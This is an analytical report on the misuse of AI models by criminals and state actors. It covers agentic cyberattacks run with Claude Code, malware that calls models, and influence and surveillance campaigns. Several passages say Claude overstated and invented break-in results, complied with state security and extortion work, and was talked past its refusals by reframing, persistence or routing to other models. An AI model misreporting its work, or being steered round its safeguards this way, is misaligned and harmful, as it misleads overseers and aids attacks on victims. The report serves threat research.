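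The capture-the-flag group got help from Gemini by asking again with a more convincing story. Anthropic says a refusal also didn't last in GTG-14021, its label for three linked operations by people connected to Chinese police and state security bodies. They used Claude for "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent.

A police academy student linked to the operations asked Claude for a weekly stability-maintenance report, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". The measures included stopping people from presenting petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. Anthropic says the refusal was correct but does not explain how the student overcame it. The student may have disguised the purpose or simply persisted.

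In another of the operations, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention, and not always because the requests were ambiguous. A local state security bureau asked for the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, which someone planning to march might also ask. But the bureau's daily reports labelled major human rights organisations as hostile forces, and its staff manual instructed Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. Claude still helped, although it had much better evidence of the purpose than in the magnetometer emails.

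Users can also learn from a refusal what to change, and in two cases they mainly changed how they described the work. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic, GTG-04001, used Claude to score the work of a radio station's staff, partly on political grounds. When Claude pointed out the political weighting, the operator gave it a neutral name and kept the scoring. In the case of GTG-84005, a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation. The operator negotiated milder wording and continued to build the same capability.

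Other refusals had more effect. The operator in the Central African Republic also wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to a version based on anonymous sources. Anthropic doesn't say how much harm this version could still have done.

Claude also refused some requests in GTG-14010, a China-linked operation that tried to recruit informants with access to Uyghur fighters in Syria. It declined several requests to help with covert interrogation and to create fake personas on a large scale, and Anthropic reports no later success with either. The refusals made the operation smaller, but the operator, who didn't speak Arabic, still got Claude to write recruitment messages in the Syrian dialect and translate the replies as they came in.

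One of the AI companies that Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's hidden reasoning. The vast majority failed. The company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. Even a very high refusal rate gives limited protection against someone who can find the exceptions and reuse them, at least until the provider finds them too.

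Persistence is risky for malicious users because repeated refusals can draw a provider's attention. People who give up after one refusal attract much less attention and are unlikely to appear in a threat report, so published cases probably make persistence look more successful than it usually is.

### Moving to another model

Users can send a refused request to another model instead of trying to persuade the first one. When Claude refused a task, CyberCartel's software automatically sent it to Moonshot's Kimi. The developers of a reseller platform for life scientists also wrote software to send refused biology prompts to more permissive models.

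Some users move to a weaker model from the same provider. One researcher spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of the researcher's thousands of messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, both in its weakest class. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

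The estimate is plausible, since Anthropic says neither model can do expert-level biology research. But Anthropic is judging its own safeguards, and the researcher evidently found the weaker models useful enough to keep using them for weeks.

Users don't always switch models to get around a refusal. CyberCartel used Grok for the information-gathering part of the system, and none of the reports say that Claude had refused to do it. The Chinese-language phishing group that Nimmo and colleagues investigated asked ChatGPT about automating more of its work with DeepSeek, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the group did so. OpenAI also found that the people behind an influence operation it had disrupted in 2024 were linked to one that Anthropic exposed in 2025. They may have moved to Claude after OpenAI banned them, or already been using both companies' models.

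Switching to another model only helps an attacker if that model is willing to do the task and good enough at it. How much a refusal by Claude or Gemini hinders an attacker therefore depends partly on the best model that won't refuse, which Anthropic and Google don't control. They also can't see what the attacker does with that model. Straiker notified Anthropic and xAI about CyberCartel, but Tom's Hardware reported that Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot.

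### Doing the refused step by other means

CyberCartel had also planned for a refusal by Kimi. If that happened, the group's software stopped querying models and ran attack code the group had written beforehand, according to DonanımHaber. AI safeguards could not block this step because it involved no model. The operation could then continue, and a model that had refused one task might still help with the next if that task looked harmless.

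The refusals may still have hindered the group. Before it built the new system, CyberCartel worked mostly by hand and with fixed scripts. Prepared code works on the systems it was written for, while an agent can examine an unfamiliar system and write code to suit it. A refusal that sends the group back to its old code removes the uplift for that step, even though the attack continues. Straiker's findings, as reported, don't include how often this happened or whether the prepared code succeeded less often.

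Anthropic revoked a compromised credential that CyberCartel had been using to reach Claude, a response that didn't depend on recognising each harmful request. This cut off both the agents that searched for ways to attack and the one that directed them, whatever they had said they were doing. It didn't affect the group's access to Kimi or its prepared code.

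## What the models do in cyberattacks

Models can help attackers with anything from correcting a line of code to running most of a break-in. Most attacks on an organisation's network go through the same stages. The attackers find a target, get into one of its computers or accounts, move to more important systems, and copy the data they want. Criminals then try to make money from the data, usually by selling it or demanding a ransom, while spies pass it to their government.

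Attackers automated part of their work long before chatbots existed. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), published on his blog MalwareTech, Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, writes that an empty web server would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated break-in attempts a day. Attackers therefore often get in automatically, but once inside, they have mostly worked by hand. A language model can take over some of this manual work because, unlike a fixed script, it can adapt to an unfamiliar system.

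The table shows the usual division of work in the attacks that Anthropic has described since August 2025. Individual cases differ.

| Stage | Work attackers give to the model | What people usually keep |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Scanning for exposed systems, researching organisations and their staff | Choosing whom to attack |
| Getting in | Testing stolen passwords, preparing phishing emails, finding and exploiting flaws | Approving the break-in |
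| Moving through the network | Mapping systems, collecting more passwords, working out what each one opens | Approving access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searching databases, copying and sorting the contents | Deciding what to take and keep |
| Making money | Estimating what a victim could pay, drafting ransom notes | Deciding how to sell or use the data |

### Two campaigns run with Claude Code

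In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and demand money for keeping it secret. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls this person GTG-2002 and says the campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

The criminal kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, with a cover story about authorised security testing and a list of preferred methods. Claude Code scanned thousands of the connection points that staff use to log in remotely. During the break-ins, it found important systems and extracted passwords. It also disguised malicious programs as Microsoft tools and suggested new disguises when the first failed.

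Claude worked on the extortion as well. The criminal threatened to publish victims' files instead of locking them, as ransomware usually does. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's finances, number of employees and legal obligations. The demands started at $75,000 and occasionally exceeded $500,000. For each victim, Claude also wrote a "profit plan" that compared blackmailing the organisation, selling its data and blackmailing the individuals named in it. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

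Anthropic has changed its view of how independently Claude worked. In August it said that Claude had made both tactical and strategic decisions. In November, comparing that case with a new one, it said that people had been "very much in the loop" in the earlier case. The meaning of "autonomous" in these reports changes as the cases get more extreme.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the GTG-1002 case to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It had built a program that divided each attack into small tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude, tracked the results and moved the attack on to the next stage. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source tools for security testing.

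Operators started an attack by entering a target, then stepped in at set points to decide whether to go from looking for flaws to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work overall.

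That estimate leaves out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says people did this work and calls it the hardest part of the operation. He thinks the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without AI. His figure is only an estimate, but the minutes and hours in Anthropic's examples make a large saving in labor plausible.

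Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins among the campaign's 30 or so targets, although CyberScoop wrote that the company had claimed at least 30 breaches. Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check all of its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

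### Espionage and extortion in 2026

Less than a year later, Anthropic found groups with very different aims using similar methods. One of them, GTG-20006, is a Russian espionage operation. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link it to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group of Russian state hackers. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were especially interested in military drones. They copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built.

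The group attacked some targets indirectly, by breaking into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirecting guests to pages that offered them malware. It was looking in particular for people connected with Ukraine, such as officials and drone manufacturers. Separately, it broke into a North African government technology authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

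GTG-20006 had also automated the upkeep of its malware with AI agents. When a security company discovers a malicious program, it can add a signature to its products, a pattern that lets them recognise the program elsewhere. The attackers then have to change the program, which used to take time and money. GTG-20006's agents monitored whether security products recognised the group's malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. The human operators mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions.

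Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around a new detection faster than defenders can produce one. In an interview published in Finch (2026), *AI malware*, Hutchins had already disputed the importance of this kind of rewriting. He says that criminals have long been able to buy malware that rewrites itself, and that defenders responded by watching what a program does instead of what its code looks like. A rewritten program still has to open the victim's files and steal their passwords. Anthropic's warning is about signatures and similar static checks, and the company doesn't report how well the rebuilt malware did against products that monitor behaviour.

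People still made each targeting decision in the Russian operation, but scheduled jobs had taken over some routine work, renewing stolen login tokens and copying files from victims' cloud storage.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014, were less selective. One French-speaking affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. The affiliate used these, along with credentials stolen from GitHub users, to get into most of the organisations in the confirmed breaches.

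Another affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The stolen data included more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 companies, which the affiliate collected in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. In a different attack, the intruders started with one stolen developer token and gained full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

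People remained heavily involved in making money from the attacks. The operators took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. One attacker also claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into and extorted.

Greater model autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage. According to Anthropic, a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. Agents mainly let an operator attack more organisations at once and at less cost, so victims who weren't worth a skilled person's time may now be worth attacking.

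### Searching for unknown flaws

To take advantage of a flaw in a program, an attacker needs code called an exploit. The most valuable exploits use zero-days, which are flaws that the program's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Finding zero-days used to require specialists, who were scarce.

GTG-10007, a group of Chinese-speaking operators probably based in Changsha, had Claude search for them continuously. Two were undergraduates at a school of computer and communication engineering. One had interned at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic describes the group's work as espionage. The group targeted about fifty organisations, took students' personal data from an education company and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency.

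The group's agents examined the software of security products and network devices, identified possible flaws and wrote exploits for them. They then tested each exploit on a copy of the product in the group's lab and revised the exploit until it worked. The agents kept working while the operators were away. One line of research on network devices produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

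The word "possible" matters because Claude often invented results for GTG-1002. But in exploit research, unlike many other tasks, an agent can discard its own false claims without a person reading them, by testing whether each exploit works on the lab copy. GTG-10007 confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product in its lab, and these are better evidence of what the agents could do than the count of possible flaws.

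Other groups have used other models for the same kind of research. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI.

In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminals planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, but attackers still needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's developers and thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the exploit.

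Google bases its conclusion partly on the style of the exploit code, which has textbook formatting, long teaching-style explanations and an invented severity score, all unusual in a criminal's private script. These are good signs that a model wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google's evidence that a model also found the flaw is the type of flaw it was. The developers had written in an exception that contradicted their own security rule. Ordinary scanning tools often miss such mistakes because the program runs normally, while a model can compare what the code does with what the developers apparently intended.

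This second argument shows only that a model could have found the flaw, not that one did. Google nevertheless has "high confidence" that AI supported both steps. It doesn't believe the criminals used Gemini, so it presumably had no record of their conversations to check.

### Malware that calls a model

Most malware written with AI is ordinary malware by the time it reaches a victim. Russia-linked attackers have used two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. A model padded both with harmless code to hide their purpose. LONGSTREAM, for example, contains 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting. CANFAIL still includes the model's comments explaining which parts of the code do nothing.

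A few malicious programs contact a model while running and act on its answer. The model generates part of the code, or decides what to do next, only when the program sends a request, which can make the program harder to recognise in advance. The program also depends on an AI service, which may refuse the request or close the account.

Google's researchers described two such programs in November 2025, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL. PROMPTFLUX uses Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus programs won't recognise it. Google judged that it was still in development or testing and couldn't yet compromise a victim's systems, according to Cybersecurity Help's *PROMPTFLUX VBS malware uses AI model API to rewrite its own code*. PROMPTSTEAL is another name for LameHug, the data-stealing program that used a free model on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported Google's discovery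 as the first known use of AI-powered malware in a real attack, which can't refer to PROMPTFLUX given Google's assessment.

Hutchins thought PROMPTFLUX could not work even in principle. Only part of his original post is still public, but Tony Gee, a security consultant, relayed the argument to Assured Intelligence (2025). He said that the program has no method of its own for avoiding antivirus software and relies on Gemini to supply one, which Gemini can't do either. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) also dismissed the programs in Google's report and called them easy to detect.

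Google has since found programs that use a model in other ways. HONESTCUE requests particular techniques for disguising code from Gemini and uses them to change itself on the victim's computer. The Android program PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to find where to tap on the screen, which is an easier task for a model. Menus differ between phones, so a fixed script fails when a button isn't where its author expected.

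The security company ESET discovered PROMPTSPY and found that the program used Gemini to keep itself in the phone's list of recent apps. Google noticed that the program receives its goal separately from its fixed instructions, and concluded that the operators could probably use it for many other tasks on the phone. The operators can also replace its Gemini API key remotely, so closing one account doesn't necessarily disable it.

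Other parts of PROMPTSPY don't need AI. It can record a victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later, and it places an invisible layer over the uninstall button so that tapping the button does nothing. Google disabled the operators' accounts and other resources, and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store. It gives no count of infected phones. PROMPTSPY shows that calling a model can be useful to malware, but not that such malware has become a common threat.

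### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined which kinds of help attackers ask for most, which individual cases can't show. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, their employer, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which Anthropic had enough detail to identify the user's methods.

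The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity and matched the methods in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue groups techniques, such as guessing passwords, under 14 broader tactics, such as getting into a network or moving through it. The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

Attackers used AI to develop malware on 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) and sought help with avoiding detection on 84.4%. They used Claude to move through a victim's network on only 54 accounts (6.5%). Most of these attackers were therefore using the model to prepare, and relatively few had it work inside a network as GTG-1002 did. The published case studies give a different picture because Anthropic picks them for being notable.

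Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. A person who had built working malware therefore got a substantial score even if Anthropic knew of no victim. Multiplying the ratings would have reduced that score to zero.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Users also asked for somewhat less help with developing tools and more with tasks inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. The 54 accounts whose users had moved through a network scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring method, since an attacker who is already inside a network is closer to doing harm.

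GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to its framework, which linked the techniques together with little human help. MITRE's catalogue has no entry for linking techniques in this way.

Like the case studies, these percentages can't show the rate of misuse, because the sample leaves out Claude's other users and anyone Anthropic never caught. Someone who asked for one phishing email and left is unlikely to be in it. Bans may also be one reason the later stages of attacks look rare. If Anthropic closed an account while its user was still writing malware, the study would contain no later stages of that attack.

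The rise in risk has a similar problem because, as the researchers acknowledge, better detection may have contributed to it. Anthropic improved its detection of cyberattacks after GTG-1002, during the second half of the study. A provider that gets better at spotting live break-ins will ban more people for them even if attackers haven't changed. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, which may well be true, but a changing share within a selected group of 832 accounts can't establish it.

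### How much skill attackers still need

In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI found that threat actors were adding AI to their existing methods to work faster, and weren't getting new kinds of attack from it. Anthropic went further in September 2026, claiming that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers".

The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic also says that none of the attacks in its report depended on an entirely new technique. They relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. OpenAI reached its conclusion a month before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, and based it largely on people who asked ChatGPT for text or code. The cases from 2026 are better evidence of what happens when agents carry out the attack themselves.

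Hutchins tested the claim about skill himself, as he describes in the interview Finch published in April 2026. When he asked models for malware while pretending to know little about programming, the results usually didn't work. When he posed as someone with moderate skills, he got working programs that used the most common methods, which antivirus software is best at detecting. AI didn't help much until he used his full expertise, when it did some of the tedious work a little faster.

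These were informal tests by one person, and an expert may be bad at imitating a beginner who keeps trying for weeks. Anthropic had already reported in August 2025 that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware. Guru and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill, as Anthropic judged it, would account for about 8% of the variation.

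Anthropic's most striking cases show much more clearly that AI saves labour than that it replaces skill, because few of the attackers were clearly beginners. GTG-20006 appears to be a professional intelligence operation, the GTG-10007 students were training for careers in security, and GTG-1002 had the expertise to build its own framework. However, anyone can now download an open-source framework such as PentAGI, which does much of what GTG-1002's did. If Klein is right that the framework was the hardest part, such frameworks lower the skill required even if the models don't improve.

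Some sceptics accept that AI saves labour. Aaron Walton, an analyst interviewed alongside Hutchins, discussed a person who had used Claude to break into Mexican government bodies. The attacker mainly exploited known flaws that the victims could have fixed. Walton thought the main benefit of Claude was that one person could do the work of a team. Klein said the same about GTG-1002.

Critics of the GTG-1002 report wanted more evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained none of the technical traces that would help other organisations recognise the attack, and that existing products could already detect the methods it described. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared such traces privately. Anthropic published traces for several groups in its September 2026 report, which partly answers Beaumont's complaint. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US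 cybersecurity agency CISA, asked how often people had to intervene and which tasks AI had actually sped up. Anthropic has since given more detail about how people and agents divide the work, but it still says little about how often the agents are wrong.

Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack's *backlash over anthropic ai cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic has commercial and political interests in this debate, but it is no longer the only source of reports of AI use in cyberattacks. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group using agents against a Japanese technology company, and Straiker uncovered CyberCartel's agents.

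Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model, and told CyberScoop that they may have wanted to be seen. Later cases suggest a simpler explanation, which is that attackers often find the help worth the risk of detection. During the following year, Russian spies, Chinese students and extortionists all used Claude for serious work.

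On 3 September 2026, a week before Anthropic published its report, Hutchins wrote on MalwareTech that AI-automated attacks were still extremely rare and that most criminals would rather buy a ready-made service than build something with AI. Anthropic selected the cases in its report, so they can't refute his claim about how common such attacks are, but they do show that some capable groups have automated the work that Hutchins says most attackers still do by hand.

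Hutchins also doubts that AI explains why attacks are getting faster. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer or account they entered to another one, or to gain greater access. That time had been falling steadily since 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster* accuses Hutchins of cherry-picking, because he trusts CrowdStrike's timings but not its claim that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89%. This is a fair objection to his confidence in the timings, but even if the 89% figure is correct, it doesn't show that AI made the average attack faster.

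The speeds in Anthropic's cases don't settle this either. A ShinyHunters affiliate took over a cloud system in three hours, but that can't be compared with CrowdStrike's average, which only measures the time until an intruder first moves to a second computer. A skilled person might have been just as quick with a single victim. The advantage of agents is clearer when one operator attacks dozens of organisations at the same time.

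Hutchins also expects cost to keep criminals away from AI. Based on a British government test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on a simulated network, he estimates that each successful break-in would cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough to hire several people instead. The estimate is for a single model that had to complete an entire attack, and the model's success rate was still rising as the testers let it do more work. The estimate also assumes that attackers pay for the model themselves, but the ShinyHunters affiliates ran attacks for about three weeks on one stolen API key, at the victim's expense.

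## Influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud

Influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud take a lot of labour, as hacking does. Running a fake newspaper takes writers and translators, and a police force that watches dissidents needs analysts to read their posts and programmers to build its databases. A model can do part of each job for the price of a subscription.

Most of what the model produces for influence campaigns looks ordinary. An employee of a Russian state-owned media outlet used Claude to write screen captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines, all routine work in a television newsroom. The deception usually lies in who publishes the work and under what name, and the model rarely has that information. Sometimes the user's instructions hint at the deception. In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings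 and present everything as confirmed.

Anthropic points out that a social media company usually notices an influence campaign once its posts are circulating, while a model provider may see it being prepared. The provider cannot see what happens to the text after the model generates it, and must search public sources to find out who read it.

### How far a campaign spreads

An influence campaign tries to manipulate public debate, usually while hiding who is behind it. To rate how far a campaign has spread, OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Nimmo now investigates such campaigns at OpenAI. The scale has six categories:

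| Category | How far the campaign has spread | Recent example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese posts on X against US tariffs |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform | A French agency's network of fake news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | A fake Israeli think tank run from Russia |
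| Four | Mainstream media | Articles by invented journalists, run from Iran |
| Five | Public comment or support from politicians or celebrities | "Dark Clark", run from Russia |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None in OpenAI's reports |

A higher category on the scale means a different kind of spread, not necessarily a larger audience, so a post that 150,000 people see on X can rank below an article in a small magazine. The scale also doesn't measure whether anybody changed their mind.

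### A think tank with real employees

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes how both groups hid behind people or organisations that seemed independent.

The Russian operation, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, ran a research organisation called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators appear to have controlled it through an invented person, Mia Clark. They recruited people in Latin America, who interviewed regional experts and wrote reports for the center's website. OpenAI thinks these employees worked in good faith and did not know they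 were working for Russians. A suspicious reader who contacted the center might therefore have spoken to a real researcher who believed in the work.

The operation seems to have aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of its work concerned politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators used ChatGPT to help forge documents that looked like leaks and write scripts for fake recordings. Some of this material spread online. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions misleading material about Ukraine's honorary consul in Panama.

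However, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them create campaign content. They may have used another company's model for that, but much of the center's published research appeared to be its employees' own work.

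OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that OpenAI had evidence the campaign had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. Some of the false claims also spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. A politician can comment on a claim by denying it, so the rating shows that the operation got attention, but not that people believed its claims.

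OpenAI found possible connections to Politology, a Russian organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin and his mercenary company, the Wagner Group. Anthropic linked the same organisation to GTG-04001, the operator in the Central African Republic who assigned scores to a radio station's staff. If both companies are right, Politology used models from both.

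The radio operation used its model much more directly than Dark Clark did. Claude wrote scripts and posts, along with employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also forged defence ministry and gendarmerie documents. Anthropic rated the operation Category Four because the station broadcast its content every day and local news outlets carried it. The organisation All Eyes on Wagner had reported that the Wagner Group created the station in 2017, before Claude existed.

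### Seven invented journalists

The operators of the Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists instead of using an organisation. The journalists were supposedly Americans or other Westerners who covered foreign affairs, and the operators offered their articles to real publications. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, which were largely about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails to editors.

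OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. OpenAI didn't identify the people behind the campaign but thought the activity looked like the work of a hired company.

Freelance journalists might use ChatGPT in the same way, to tidy up an article and write a pitch. The editors had more information than the model because they could look up the author. Some of the invented journalists had social media accounts that made them look real, but in at least one case the platform's transparency settings showed that the accounts were in Iran.

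The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of comments on the war in English and Persian. The comments typically drew single- or double-digit numbers of likes, views and replies, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*. The same operators used the same model on much the same subject in both efforts, but only the articles had a publisher with an audience.

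### Whether AI explains a campaign's reach

OpenAI has studied about 30 influence operations since early 2024. Those that got into traditional media tended to reach larger audiences than those that stayed on social media, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*. Nimmo had already said in May 2024 that AI helped with volume and translation but not with distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). None of the operations in OpenAI's first report rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

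The ratings are weak evidence that placement matters, because placement is part of the scale's definition of Category Four. A campaign that gets an article into a newspaper will score higher than one that doesn't, however few people read the article, so audience figures are better evidence.

The clearest figures come from Fish Food, an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin Telegram brand. A user generated seven posts from a single prompt, and six X accounts published them. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the most viewed post got more than 150,000 views and the least viewed got 57. The accounts had between 827 and over 600,000 followers. The texts differed, but wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Even if models prove persuasive in experiments, their posts can't persuade many people when few see them.

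Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that used Claude to rewrite real news stories with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, roughly ninety times as many as Bogus Bylines placed, and more than 250 fake commenters promoted them on X. Despite this volume, most of the content got little visible response, and Anthropic rated the network Category Two. Anthropic also says it caught the network early, so some of the sites might have found readers later.

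A fake institution may not find an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts that sent people to its website. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled there were copies of work by real academics. The institute's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers each, but individual posts got few views, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Three.

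Among Anthropic's cases, state media with existing audiences reached the most real people, though the results varied. One post that a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova produced with Claude got about 2,000 views on Telegram, while some of the text another user wrote for a Russian broadcaster went on air.

This evidence suggests that AI isn't enough to win an audience, but it doesn't show whether AI helps, because every operation in OpenAI's record used ChatGPT and there are none without AI for comparison. AI may also help operations get their articles published. Editors might have turned down the Bogus Bylines articles if the English had been poor, and without a model, an advertising agency would have needed a large staff to run 70 news sites in 20 languages. OpenAI says the two operations it exposed in October "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with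 AI making some of the work easier.

### Operators who exaggerate

Campaign operators are unreliable judges of their own success. Dark Clark's operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents in the target countries that they could take credit for, even ones they had nothing to do with. The Bogus Bylines operators used a deceptive calculation to measure their success on social media, possibly to look more effective. Both groups wrote internal reports, in which operators who have to justify a budget have a reason to exaggerate.

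Companies that sell influence have an obvious motive to exaggerate their reach. Anthropic found links between GTG-84005, an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia, and a technology company in Istanbul. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and sorted voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies using census and electoral data. Its dashboard reported engagement in the millions for one senior official's account. Users could also set the number of artificial views each account would receive, and Anthropic saw a request for one million on behalf of the prime minister. Anthropic couldn't verify any of the dashboard's figures, and it rated the campaign Category Two.

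An operation's internal reports are better evidence of what it tried to do. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described what the user called "cyber special operations", an effort to silence the Chinese government's critics at home and abroad. OpenAI concluded that the effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that the operators did much of the work with Chinese models on their own computers.

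### Building surveillance systems

Influence operations often include some surveillance, because people who want to harass or silence critics first have to know who they are. The radio operator in the Central African Republic kept updated files on opposition politicians, and an Iranian operation copied an activist's account and used the copy to talk to his contacts inside Iran.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar overlap. The users of a group of Chinese accounts, who had been producing cartoons about US tariffs, also asked ChatGPT to outline a system for monitoring public opinion. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but gave no ideas for collecting it.

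The people using the accounts had told ChatGPT what the system was for. A programmer can leave out the purpose, because surveillance software consists largely of databases, search pages and code that matches records, and a phone company needs the same things to handle customer complaints.

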